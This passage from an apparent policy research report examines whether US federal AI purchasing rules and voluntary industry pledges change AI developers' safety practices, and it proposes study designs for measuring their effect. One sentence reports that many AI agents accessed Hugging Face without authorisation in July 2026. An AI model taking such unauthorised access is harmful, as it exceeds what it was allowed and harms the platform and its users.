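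Company size also makes the effect hard to isolate. Wang and colleagues scored how well companies kept their White House commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) can afford both large safety teams and staff who specialise in federal sales, so government sales and good safety scores would tend to go together even if neither affected the other.

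### Where the texts overlap

The table compares US federal purchasing texts with three joint pledges: the 2023 White House commitments, the 2024 Seoul pledge and the 2026 White House accord. A company's own safety framework may promise more.

| Practice | Contract text | Joint commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Only in contracts** | | |
| Report incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours | GSA clause | None |
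| Report weaker guardrails within seven days | GSA clause | None |
| Don't train on government data without permission | GSA clause | None |
| Test regularly for ideological bias | Energy Department | None |
| **Only in commitments** | | |
| Protect unreleased model weights | None | 2023 commitments |
| Test or monitor models for biological, chemical and cyber risks | None | 2023 commitments, 2026 accord |
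| Reward outsiders who find flaws | None | 2023 commitments |
| Stop if risks exceed published thresholds | None | Seoul pledge |
| Hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee | None | 2026 accord |
| **In both** | | |
| Describe the model's capabilities and test results | White House memo | 2023 commitments |
| State appropriate and inappropriate uses | White House memo | 2023 commitments |
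| Test for bias | White House memo (results on request), Energy Department | 2023 commitments, as part of societal risks |

The categories overlap somewhat. In 2023, for example, companies also promised to share information about attempts to get around safeguards, which could include some incidents that GSA wants to hear about, although the companies did not commit to a 72-hour deadline.

If a developer publishes a better model card, the texts alone don't establish whether an agency or an earlier promise caused it. A seven-day notice to GSA is easier to attribute, because the developer would have little other reason to send one. Similarly, a new board committee in January 2027 would probably be a result of the accord. But most of the practices required only by contracts concern government data or notices to the government, so the effects that are easiest to attribute to purchasing rules are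 among the least likely to help anyone outside government.

### Did companies keep their commitments?

If companies had ignored their voluntary commitments, the effect of procurement rules would be much easier to separate. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept the eight White House commitments by turning them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to December 31, 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

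The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored 13.3%. Companies did well on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that make no audio or images met the requirement by default. They did badly on rewarding outside reports of flaws (34.4%) and worse on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure must be right. With three questions for each of the 16 companies, 22.9% would mean 11 positive answers out of 48. But only five companies scored anything and none got full marks, so there were at most ten positive answers.

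These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would get a zero. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the companies had promised to publish only some of the information.

A high score also doesn't show that the commitment changed anything. Part of the search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so a score could include work done before the first companies signed in July. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future signatories report what they changed because they signed.

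Wan and colleagues tracked disclosure over a longer period, using an index with 100 indicators. (Two researchers worked on both studies, so the studies aren't fully independent.) The average score went from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then back to about 41 in 2025. It would be easy to conclude that commitments worked for a year and then failed, but the method changed each time:

- In 2023 the researchers scored information that companies had already published.
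- In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.
- In 2025 they revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies.

Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. But the averages don't show how much of the 17-point fall came from such changes and how much came from the new method.

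The index's findings suggest that private customers are another cause of disclosure. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than the rest and took the top three places. A bank that buys a model has many of the same questions as a government agency, so a developer may write a document for the bank that later looks like compliance with a government purchasing rule.

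Signatories of the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Signing may have encouraged them to disclose more, or the code may have appealed to companies that already did.

### When a contract copies what companies already do

Procurement rules can influence developers' practices, but existing practices can also influence the rules. By the end of 2024, all 16 companies in the White House study described their models' capabilities, and all except Apple said what people should not use them for. Almost a year later, in a December 2025 memo, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to request model cards and acceptable use policies. Compliance measured in 2026 would probably be close to complete, but it was already close to complete before the memo.

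Officials have good reason to copy existing practice, because an agency can't buy anything if no vendor can meet its requirements. According to MeriTalk, the GSA clause requires "commercially reasonable" means of human oversight, which ties the duty to what the market can supply. Suppliers' comments also shaped the clause. One group that commented was the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts.

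If officials choose requirements because most companies already meet them, rules and practices will match closely even if the rules have no effect. Such a requirement could still stop a company from dropping a practice later, the way AI21 Labs dropped some of its disclosures.

### Acting before the rule applies

A before-and-after study of the GSA clause could start its "after" period on any of several dates, from the first draft in March 2026 to the effective date in October, or later for many vendors with existing Schedule contracts.

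Suppose the developer in the example scores 55 because of its commitment. It reads the June draft and improves to 57, then reaches 58 when the clause takes effect. A study that measures from October would find an effect of 1 point instead of 3.

Starting in March wouldn't fully solve this. According to JD Supra (2026), the March draft covered commercial AI services that support GSA's contractors. Even a developer with no federal contract therefore had reason to prepare, and might have started replacing foreign components to satisfy a ban that GSA later dropped. Government purchasing would then have changed the developer's practices through a requirement that never took effect.

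Companies can also change their safety practices because they expect new laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the new accord legal force. A signatory that hires an auditor might be keeping its promise, preparing for a law or hoping to make one unnecessary by acting voluntarily.

### Laws and events in the same months

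Laws also make the effect of procurement rules harder to isolate, because they bind developers whether or not those developers sell to governments. The EU's AI Act began imposing duties on developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

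| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies sign the White House commitments | Commitment |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies sign | Commitment |
| May 2024 | 16 companies sign the Seoul pledge | Commitment |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Law |
| April 2025 | The White House issues a general memo on buying AI | Purchasing rule |
| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order on unbiased AI | Purchasing rule |
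| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin | Law |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs the frontier AI act | Law |
| December 11, 2025 | The White House issues the memo on unbiased AI | Purchasing rule |
| January 1, 2026 | California's act takes effect | Law |
| January 9, 2026 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" wording in defence contracts | Purchasing rule |
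| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic's revised safety policy takes effect | Commitment |
| February 27, 2026 | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic | Purchasing rule |
| March 6, 2026 | GSA publishes its first draft clause | Draft purchasing rule |
| May 8, 2026 | The Energy Department issues its clause | Purchasing rule |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary scheme for government scrutiny of models before release | Commitment |
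| June 17, 2026 | GSA publishes its second draft | Draft purchasing rule |
| September 28, 2026 | GSA issues the final clause | Purchasing rule |
| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Commitment |
| October 19, 2026 | The GSA clause takes effect | Purchasing rule |
| December 3, 2026 | The signatories agree on dates for carrying out the accord | Commitment |

Adding a law as a third influence raises the number of possible outcomes for one developer from four to eight. A law can also reduce what a purchasing rule adds. If the law would have raised the example developer's score from 55 to 57 without the rule, and the score reaches 58 with all three influences, the rule has added 1 point.

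Security incidents can also prompt companies to change their practices. In July 2026, many AI agents accessed Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects this and similar breaches to growing enforcement pressure, including an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A developer that tightened its security that autumn would have had strong reasons to do so even without a new contract term.

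### Two collisions

Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, took effect on February 24, 2026, three days before Trump told agencies to stop using the company's products. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had weakened its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

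The directive imposing the ban can't have caused a policy that was already in effect. Hegseth's ultimatum is also an unlikely cause, because he delivered it the day the policy took effect, and a company needs longer than that to rewrite its safety framework. But Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing over limits on military use since the previous autumn, so pressure from a buyer could have played some part. Competition is a simpler explanation. Monthly data on Anthropic's practices couldn't show whether the policy or the ban came first, because both fell in the same month.

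The other overlap came in September, when GSA issued its clause on the 28th and the companies signed the White House accord the next day (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, although GSA had issued binding terms for some of their sales the day before.

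The accord fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to verify those controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

The timing of a new practice is only weak evidence of whether the clause or the voluntary commitments caused it. The clause took effect on October 19, while the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first board committee meeting by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A practice that appears in early November might be slightly more likely to come from the clause, but signatories can start work on their promises early, and many vendors come under the clause late.

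### What evaluators made of the 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Its 33/50 programme aimed to cut national releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and the EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target a year early. Companies faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out, and those that joined got certificates and good publicity.

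It looked like a clear success for a voluntary scheme. But Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, a preliminary draft, list other reasons for releases to fall:

- The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, already required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals.
- Changes to the Clean Air Act in 1990 meant that companies expected strict standards for these chemicals later.
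- Factories had begun to publish their toxic releases, which brought bad publicity to the worst polluters.
- The programme measured progress from 1988, so companies could claim credit for cuts they had made before it existed.

The treaty alone could explain about a quarter of the fall. The two ozone-depleting chemicals made up about 14% of releases in 1988. Their releases fell by 86% during the programme, while releases of the other 15 chemicals fell by 40%. The two chemicals therefore account for about 12 of the roughly 46 percentage points by which total releases fell.

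Evaluators could compare companies that joined with companies that didn't, but even the simple comparison depended on which ones they included. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, report these reductions between 1991 and 1995:

| Group | Joined | Did not join | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 |
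| Publicly traded companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 |
| All facilities of participating companies in the EPA's data | 52.3% | 39.5% | 12.8 |
| Facilities of participating companies in the study | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 |

The facility rows exist because a company counted as a participant even if only one of its factories had joined. Vidovic and Khanna compared factories that made their own commitment with others whose parent companies had joined. After allowing for each factory's past emissions, government inspections and local conditions, they concluded that the factories would have cut their emissions just as much without taking part.

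Their estimates are less clear than this conclusion suggests. One of the three main versions showed a significant reduction among the factories that joined. The other two showed reductions of roughly 40%, but were too uncertain to rule out zero. Only 126 of the 2,034 factories in this analysis had joined. A larger sample with 792 participants also showed no significant effect, which makes the conclusion more convincing.

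Bi and Khanna (a different Khanna) found the opposite. Using data from 12,463 facilities, they estimated that emissions fell 35% faster at participating facilities. The effect extended to the 15 chemicals that the ozone treaty didn't cover, so the treaty could not fully explain it. Most of the benefit came from facilities that joined in the first year. Those that joined later did not do significantly better than non-participants.

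Innes and Sam (2008) also found that the programme reduced pollution, but they argue that companies joined because they expected less scrutiny from regulators, which they then received. If they are right, the programme worked through the threat of enforcement, and the same voluntary pledge might have achieved little under a regulator that companies didn't fear. The 2026 accord could work in a similar way if its signatories expect gentler treatment from the White House or Congress.

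Vidovic and Khanna count three earlier studies that found the programme effective and three that didn't. Evaluators disagreed even though companies had to report their emissions by law, the list of chemicals stayed the same, and thousands of factories had not joined. Frontier AI is harder to study because there are perhaps a dozen important developers, and researchers rely on an index that changes from year to year and on evidence that the companies mostly choose to publish themselves.

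## Comparisons that existing rules make possible

The economists who disagreed about the 33/50 programme at least had yearly emissions figures that the law required companies to report. AI developers file no such figures on their safety practices, so anyone studying purchasing rules must first decide what to measure.

### What a study could measure

| Outcome | Source of the data | Conduct or paper? |
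|---|---|---|
| Wording of model cards and use policies | Web archives, edit histories on model-sharing sites | Paper |
| Vendors' answers to agencies | The GovAI Coalition's registry of FactSheets | Paper |
| Behaviour of government and commercial versions | The same test questions, put to both versions after every update | Conduct, where it shows in the model's outputs |
| Incident and change notices | Contracting officers' files | A mixture |
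| Security certifications | Approval dates in FedRAMP's public list | Conduct, as an assessor saw it at one point in time |

Documents are the easiest outcome to collect, and old copies exist from before any of the AI purchasing rules. But a developer can lengthen a model card without running another test, and it can be unclear which date a card's text reflects. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for references to the EU's AI Act. The site dates every edit, so they could exclude edits made after September 2, 2026, but the model cards they downloaded may have included changes up to September 27. A three-week gap hardly matters for a trend over several years, but it could spoil a study of whether developers reacted before or after October 19, when the GSA clause took effect.

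According to Kuehnert and colleagues, completing a FactSheet has become an initial requirement for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. A new FactSheet therefore mostly shows that a vendor wanted access to those buyers.

Repeated tests come closest to measuring conduct. A tester could put the same 500 questions about hacking to the government and commercial versions of a model on the same day, record how often each refuses, and repeat this after every update. Outsiders can test the commercial version but need an agency's help to test the government one. The Office of Management and Budget lets agencies ask vendors for tools that compare outputs across models, so some agencies may already be able to run these tests. The tester has to start early because nobody can test a version after the developer withdraws it.

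Behavioural tests can't cover everything in a contract. *BMMS* (2026), a project that measures language models' behaviour against policy texts, starts from the idea that disclosure laws govern what a system outputs, while conduct rules govern what a company does. Only 22.6% of the material from the Colorado AI Act qualified for its measurements, which was within the predicted range. The share for the EU's rule that people must know when they are talking to an AI fell below its predicted range, because the rule is formally a duty on the provider to design the system that way. Similarly, a test of outputs can't show whether a developer protects its model weights.

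Counts of notices are easy to misread because they depend on how many incidents a developer detects. If a developer has ten incidents one year and reports the four it detects, then has eight the next year and reports the seven it detects, its notices nearly double even though it had fewer incidents and got better at finding them. GSA's clause also requires a notice within 72 hours after a contractor learns of a material violation, according to Legal 500. A careful contractor will probably learn of more violations than a careless one. These notices also can't be compared with an earlier period, because the duty is new.

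A more useful measure would check notices against outside tests. If tests show that a model's guardrails became much weaker on June 1, a researcher could check whether GSA received a notice by June 8. The researcher would need access to files that GSA has no obvious reason to publish.

FedRAMP approvals have clear dates and involve an outside assessor, but they cover only security. The date depends partly on how long the assessor and the government take, so a late approval doesn't mean the developer improved its security late.

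### Difference-in-differences, and a third difference

A difference-in-differences study of the GSA clause would compare the affected developers, those that sell to the government (vendors), with developers that don't. The scores are invented.

| Group and practices | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors, practices only in the clause | 40 | 62 | 22 |
| Vendors, practices only in pledges | 50 | 64 | 14 |
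| Non-vendors, practices only in the clause | 35 | 47 | 12 |
| Non-vendors, practices only in pledges | 45 | 56 | 11 |

A before-and-after study would attribute the vendors' entire 22-point gain to the clause. Non-vendors, who weren't subject to the clause, gained 12 points on the same practices, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 22 − 12 = 10 points.

Ten may still be too high. Vendors also gained 3 points more than non-vendors on the pledge practices, which the clause doesn't mention. Perhaps they were growing faster and hiring more safety staff. A triple difference removes this general advantage as well:

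*(22 − 14) − (12 − 11) = 8 − 1 = 7*

The pledge practices serve as a built-in placebo because the rule shouldn't affect them. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) gives a similar example from the job market, a ban on asking applicants about criminal records. Employers that didn't ask before the ban are the placebo group because the ban changes nothing for them.

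A researcher using this design would start with the practices that appear in only one of the two kinds of text. Some would first have to be restated so that they apply to any developer. For example, a developer that isn't a government vendor has no contracting officer, so it can't send GSA a notice of weaker guardrails. The researcher would have to score a more general practice, such as testing guardrails before each update and warning customers when they get weaker.

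The estimate of 7 is correct only under several assumptions:

- Without the clause, the gap between the two kinds of practice would have changed equally at vendors and non-vendors. In the example, the clause practices would have gained 1 point more than the pledge practices in both groups.
- No developer had reacted to the clause when the researcher took the "before" scores. GSA published its first draft in March 2026, so those scores should be older than that.
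- The clause did not affect non-vendors, and it did not affect anyone's pledge practices.
- The scoring method stayed the same, and a point means the same for each kind of practice.

The assumption about gaps is weaker than the one behind ordinary difference-in-differences, because it allows vendors to improve faster than non-vendors on both kinds of practice. It fails if something raises only one kind of practice, mainly at vendors. The White House accord of September 2026 did roughly that. All six signatories sell AI or chips, most have government business, and the accord commits them to practices that the GSA clause doesn't require. If the accord alone added 4 points to vendors' pledge practices, the triple-difference estimate would be 4 points too low. A researcher could reduce the problem by using only practices from the 2023 commitments, which were already three years old, and excluding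 outside audits and board committees.

### Why spillover makes the estimate too small

Suppose that 4 of the non-vendors' 12 points came from the clause. Perhaps they copied a test that a vendor had published, or their private customers started asking for what the government gets. Without the clause, non-vendors would have gained only 8 points on these practices, and the calculation would have been:

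*(22 − 14) − (8 − 11) = 8 + 3 = 11*

The clause therefore raised vendors' scores by 11 points and non-vendors' scores by 4, but the researcher sees only the difference of 7. If non-vendors had copied all of the vendors' changes, the estimate would be zero. A result of zero could mean either that the clause did nothing or that it changed the whole industry.

Comparing the government and commercial versions of a developer's model has the same problem. If the developer changes its main model because of a contract, both versions change and the difference between them stays at zero.

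Researchers can look for spillover by dividing the non-vendors according to how easily the clause could influence them. Simcoe and Toffel did something similar when they studied cities that bordered a city with a green building rule. For AI, one group could be non-vendors that share outside testers with vendors or compete with them for bank customers, and the other could be non-vendors with few such links. A larger gain in the group with close links would suggest spillover, though those companies may also resemble vendors in other ways.

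The estimate can also be too large if vendors comply with the clause by moving staff away from pledge practices. Suppose vendors gained 14 points on the pledge practices but would have gained 17 without this shift. The true effect on the clause practices would then be (22 − 17) − (12 − 11) = 4, not 7, and the 3 points lost on other safety work would offset most of that gain. Researchers should therefore publish all four gains, not just the final number.

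### Four possible designs

A triple difference still needs a reason why the rule reached some developers, products or buyers and not others, and existing rules provide at least four. All the designs in the table are proposals, and no known study applies any of them to AI purchasing.

| Source of variation | Comparison | Main data | Main threat | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option dates | Contracts with early and late options | Contract records, delivered documents and versions | The parties change the dates | Look for the same jump at options before the rule |
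| Edges of the GSA clause | Products just inside and just outside it | Solicitations, product documents, tests | Products on both sides share a model | Follow products that only the March draft covered |
| Dependence on public sales | Developers with high and low public shares | Company accounts, GSA sales data | Dependent companies differ in other ways | Compare earlier trends, then pledge practices |
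| Adoption by different buyers | Early, late and never-adopting buyers | Policies, contracts, FactSheets | Keen buyers adopt first | Compare trends before adoption |

### Contracts with early and late options

Under the White House memo on unbiased AI, agencies should add its new terms to existing contracts by the next option. Two agencies might have signed similar chatbot contracts in early 2025, before the president's order existed, one with an option in March 2026 and the other with an option in March 2027. For the year between those dates, only the first contract should contain the new terms, because of when the options fall and not because of either agency's interest in safety.

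This is probably the best of the four designs for measuring what the terms change for the agency itself. It's weaker for company-wide practices, because a developer that trains a better model in response to the March 2026 option will probably give it to both agencies, and the comparison will then miss the improvement. A researcher could instead use the date of each developer's earliest option, but that gives only one date per developer, and there are very few developers.

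Option dates also change. The near-free OneGov deals are agreements, not ordinary options, but they show how easily an end date can move. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports that Anthropic's $1 offer began in August 2025 and was due to expire on October 31, 2026. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* reports that this date was already an extension. A few days before that date, GSA announced a new agreement with a 40% discount on Claude, charged by usage. Google's offer of $0.47 per agency was due to end on November 15.

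These deals would make poor test cases for other reasons too. The companies made their original offers after the president's order, so they could have chosen the dates with the neutrality principles in mind. The renewal also replaced a price of almost nothing with a charge for actual use, which gives a developer a new reason to please the customer just as any new terms take effect. OpenAI had already moved to a 27-month deal. If that deal began in September 2026, it will run until about December 2028, a year after the White House memo is due to expire.

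When dates move, a standard approach is to use the date in the original contract. Suppose that by the end of 2026, 80% of contracts with early scheduled options contain the new terms, against 20% of those with late ones. If the early group scores 6 points higher on the documents and notices it receives, the average effect among contracts that gained the terms because of their schedule is 6 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 10 points. This is valid only if the scheduled date affects the score solely through the new terms. *Triple Instrumented Difference-in-Differences* (2025) sets out the assumptions for combining this approach with a triple difference.

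A vendor might tidy up its documents before every renewal, whether or not an AI rule applies. Researchers can check this by looking at options that agencies exercised in 2023 and 2024. If scores also rose by 6 points then, the memo probably isn't the cause.

For GSA's Schedule contracts, a researcher should use the date GSA sends the contract change rather than the date the contractor accepts it. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is about to Start* (2026), which discusses the March draft, predicted that contractors would have 60 days to accept. It also notes that GSA can decline to exercise options for those that don't. Well-prepared companies might accept earlier than struggling ones, so the acceptance date partly reflects how good a company's practices already were.

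### Products at the edge of the clause

The GSA clause's coverage has two limits, one on material features and one on government data. Products just inside and just outside these limits could be quite similar.

The limit on government data probably doesn't provide a useful comparison, because few purchased models handle no government data. According to Mondaq, government data includes the model's outputs as well as what officials type in. Almost any chatbot that an official uses for work will therefore produce some.

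The "material feature" limit is more promising. One company might sell an agency a drafting assistant, which the clause covers, and an accounting package with a small help chatbot, which it probably exempts as incidental. A researcher could compare how the company tests and documents each product before and after October 2026. Studying one company removes differences in size, management and voluntary pledges. However, if both products run on the same model, any improvement to the model will affect both.

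Companies and officials can also influence whether the clause covers a product. A vendor could describe its chatbot as a minor feature, and a contracting officer can apply the clause to a product that would otherwise be exempt. The researcher should therefore classify products from descriptions written before March 2026.

GSA's March draft is a useful check because it was the only version that covered AI other than LLMs. A tool that detects cracks in photographs of bridges, for example, was covered by the proposed clause for about three months and then excluded. If its vendor improved its practices in April, companies were reacting to drafts, and a study that starts in October will miss part of the effect. A sharp improvement in October would probably have a cause other than the clause.

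It would be harder to judge whether vendors acted in anticipation after June. GSA published its second draft that month and asked for comments before deciding between a deviation and formal rulemaking, so a vendor could reasonably have started work at once or waited another year.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes an open-weight model as one whose training code and data are not public. A model with public weights and code but private data doesn't fit neatly into that category, and it isn't fully open either. The distinction between fully open and open-weight models matters only for passing on terms about foreign origin and control. A comparison could show whether those terms make contractors keep better records of where a model comes from, or perhaps make them prefer fully open models, but it would reveal little about testing or safeguards.

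The White House memo's exemption for free, open-source LLMs is also only partial, because the memo still directs agencies to check these models for alignment with the Unbiased AI Principles before use.

### Developers that depend on public sales

If purchasing rules matter, developers that earn more from governments should react more. With this design, nobody has to be entirely unaffected.

Suppose one company earned 40% of its revenue from governments before the rule and gains 14 points, while another earned 2% and gains 6. The first company's gain is 8 points larger and its government share of revenue is 38 percentage points higher, which works out to about 0.2 points per percentage point. If the relationship is a straight line, the rule added only about 0.4 points at the second company, and most of its 6-point gain had other causes. A real study would estimate this line from many companies.

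The share of a developer's business that comes from the public sector must date from before the rule, since companies with better safety practices might win more public business afterwards. For US developers, that probably means a figure from 2024 or early 2025. Few developers publish this figure. Anthropic's came out in a lawsuit, but it was a forecast for 2026.

GSA may soon have better data. In March 2026 it proposed that all Schedule contractors report detailed sales every quarter, extending the requirement to 112 previously exempt categories of goods and services, according to Washington Technology's *GSA proposes sweeping changes to Multiple Award Schedule program* (2026). But the reports would cover only sales through the Schedule, and they might credit a reseller's sale of a model to the reseller rather than the developer. Data that start in 2026 also come too late to show which companies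 depended on public sales before the rules.

The main threat to this comparison is that companies selling mostly to governments differ from the rest in other ways. They tend to be used to audits, and many employ people who have worked with classified information. Such a company may have tightened its security after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face faster than a consumer chatbot company did, whatever its contracts required. A researcher should check whether the two kinds of company followed similar trends before 2025, and then whether pledge practices also rose faster at companies with large public shares. If pledge practices did rise faster there, the public share is capturing effects other than the clause's.

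This design seems least useful for leading developers, which matter most. They probably all get a small share of their revenue from the public sector, so nearly all the variation would come from integrators and smaller firms. That share also wouldn't reflect threats to private revenue, such as the Pentagon's against Anthropic.

### Buyers that adopted terms at different times

The Energy Department issued its AI clause in May 2026, and GSA's took effect in October. Many cities started using GovAI Coalition templates earlier, and others have no AI terms at all. Simcoe and Toffel used this kind of variation to study green buildings, and an AI study could likewise match each city that adopted the templates with a similar city that hadn't.

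The outcome would have to be local, such as what vendors disclose to each city or which settings they turn on for it. Architects and builders work in a region, but a city that adopts strict terms can't have its own frontier model. If a national developer changes its model for everyone, cities without strict terms also get the change.

It's also difficult to say when a city adopted a template. Some agencies make the FactSheet a formal purchasing requirement, while others use it in early conversations with vendors, and a study should treat these as different policies. Cities also get much of their AI outside formal purchasing, so a city could adopt a strict template and still acquire nearly all its AI without it. Contract files would give better dates than council announcements and would show how much of the city's AI the terms covered.

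The cities that adopt the rules first are probably the ones whose staff already ask vendors difficult questions. Matching cities on size and budget only partly solves this, so a researcher should also check whether vendors' answers to the early adopters were already improving before adoption. If vendors' documentation of ordinary software, such as payroll systems, improved at the same time, the cause may be better purchasing staff rather than the rules.

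### Why a simple regression can mislead

When buyers adopt a rule at different times, researchers have often fitted one regression to all the data, allowing for permanent differences between buyers and for yearly changes that affect all buyers. This can give badly wrong results because the regression also compares late adopters with early ones.

Each of three hypothetical cities has a score for what vendors give it, and only the rule changes the scores. The rule adds 4 points in its first year and 10 in its second, as staff learn to use it.

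| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A, adopts in 2025 | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| City B, adopts in 2026 | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| City C, never adopts | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With only cities A and B, the 2025 comparison correctly gives an effect of 4, because A gains 4 points and B gains none. In 2026, B gains 4 points while A gains 6, so the comparison gives −2, as if the rule had made B worse. The regression averages the two estimates, which gives 1. The true effects are 4 and 10 in city A and 4 in city B, an average of 6. Adding city C raises the regression estimate to 4, which is still too low.

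Callaway and Sant'Anna (2021), among others, address this problem by estimating the effect separately for each group of adopters in each year, comparing each group only with places that haven't adopted yet or never will. Comparing A and B with C gives effects of 4, 10 and 4, which average 6. If every city had adopted by 2026, there would be no city left to compare with that year, and a study should report only the effect for 2025.

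The fix doesn't carry over directly to a triple difference. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that pooling everyone who hasn't adopted yet into one comparison group, a common practice in difference-in-differences, can bias a triple difference. The paper explains how to use several comparison groups instead and provides software for R.

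They also warn that subtracting one difference-in-differences estimate from another, as in the 7-point example, is generally invalid if the assumption about trends holds only for companies with similar characteristics. That is probably the case in AI, where a developer with thousands of staff is unlikely to improve at the same rate as one with thirty. Simple subtraction helps explain the idea, but a real study should use their methods if it has enough companies to adjust for size.

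### The nearest study so far

The study of Hugging Face by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues is the closest existing work on AI, although it concerns a law rather than a purchasing rule. They searched more than 4.2 million model, data set and application cards, over a million discussions and 73 million edits for explicit references to the AI Act. Two people labelled the 3,332 matches by hand and discarded 1,764, leaving fewer than 1,600 genuine references. Most of the false matches came from the search term "AIA", which also matched the code for the Arosi language and stretches of garbled text.

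Most of the references in model cards were claims about compliance or about who was responsible for it, for example that users must make sure they follow the law. There was much less about how to comply, which is fairly discouraging for anyone who wants to use model cards as evidence of conduct. However, the search would have missed any developer that improved its documentation because of the Act without naming it.

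The researchers aimed to describe how people refer to the Act, and they had no comparison group. To estimate the Act's effect, a researcher could use the same edit histories to compare documentation for general-purpose models, which came under the Act's duties in August 2025, with documentation for narrower models that didn't. A procurement study could also use this method, but Hugging Face mostly hosts downloadable models. Developers of closed models publish their model cards elsewhere, so the researcher would need archived copies of those cards.

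The claim that procurement rules change companies' behaviour is plausible, and the hiring and green building studies support it for other markets, but it still needs to be tested for AI. Some writers already treat it as established. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), for example, states that strict procurement standards influence the behaviour of companies seeking lucrative government contracts.

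Anyone who tests it will have to make many choices, such as which practices belong to the clause and when the "before" period ends, and could easily pick the ones that give a striking result. Publishing those choices in advance would help. The *BMMS* project wrote its predictions into its code before the relevant runs and reported the ones it got wrong. It also admits that outsiders can't verify that nobody altered the predictions later, which a timestamped public registry would have let them do. There may still be time to register the choices for a study of GSA's Schedule contracts, because many vendors come under the clause only when GSA changes their contracts.

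## Randomised rollouts and evidence from a handful of companies

A government could avoid many of the problems with those designs by randomly choosing which contracts get a safety term first. Careful vendors and keen buyers would then be about equally common in both groups. This could work well for studying small vendors and resellers, which number in the hundreds, but it can't show much about the few companies that train the leading models.

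### How an agency could run a trial

Suppose an agency expects to publish 160 solicitations for LLM tools in a year. It sorts them into pairs of similar size and purpose, then tosses a coin to decide which solicitation in each pair applies a safety clause from the first day of the contract and which applies it from month 13. The clause might require the vendor to test the product's guardrails before and after every update and report any weakening.

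An outside tester who doesn't know which group a product belongs to scores each vendor's practices when the contract is awarded, after six months and after 12 months. The tester must check directly for weaker guardrails, because only the early group has to report them. The comparison ends at month 12 because the clause then applies to both groups.

The main analysis groups contracts by the result of the coin toss and compares the groups' average scores. A contract stays in its assigned group even if an officer forgot to include the clause. Dropping such contracts would spoil the comparison, because officers who forget the clause may also choose vendors less carefully. The agency should publish its analysis plan before the first toss.

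Vendors in the later group know the clause is coming and may prepare for it, which would make the measured effect too small. The clause can also change who bids, as one green requirement seems to have done in Swedish cleaning contracts. The early group could then score higher because weaker vendors stayed away, even if no vendor had changed its practices. An agency that only wants safer products may not mind, but a researcher who wants to know whether the clause changes companies' practices should randomise after contracts are awarded, when the set of vendors is fixed.

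The agency could also give every vendor the same clause and randomise how it checks compliance. Half of the vendors would only sign a statement, and the other half would also have their products tested. GSA has already reserved the right to run automated assessments, so it could probably choose products for testing by lottery without changing any contract. This would help settle whether a clause works without checks, a question on which the defence cybersecurity audits gave only suggestive evidence.

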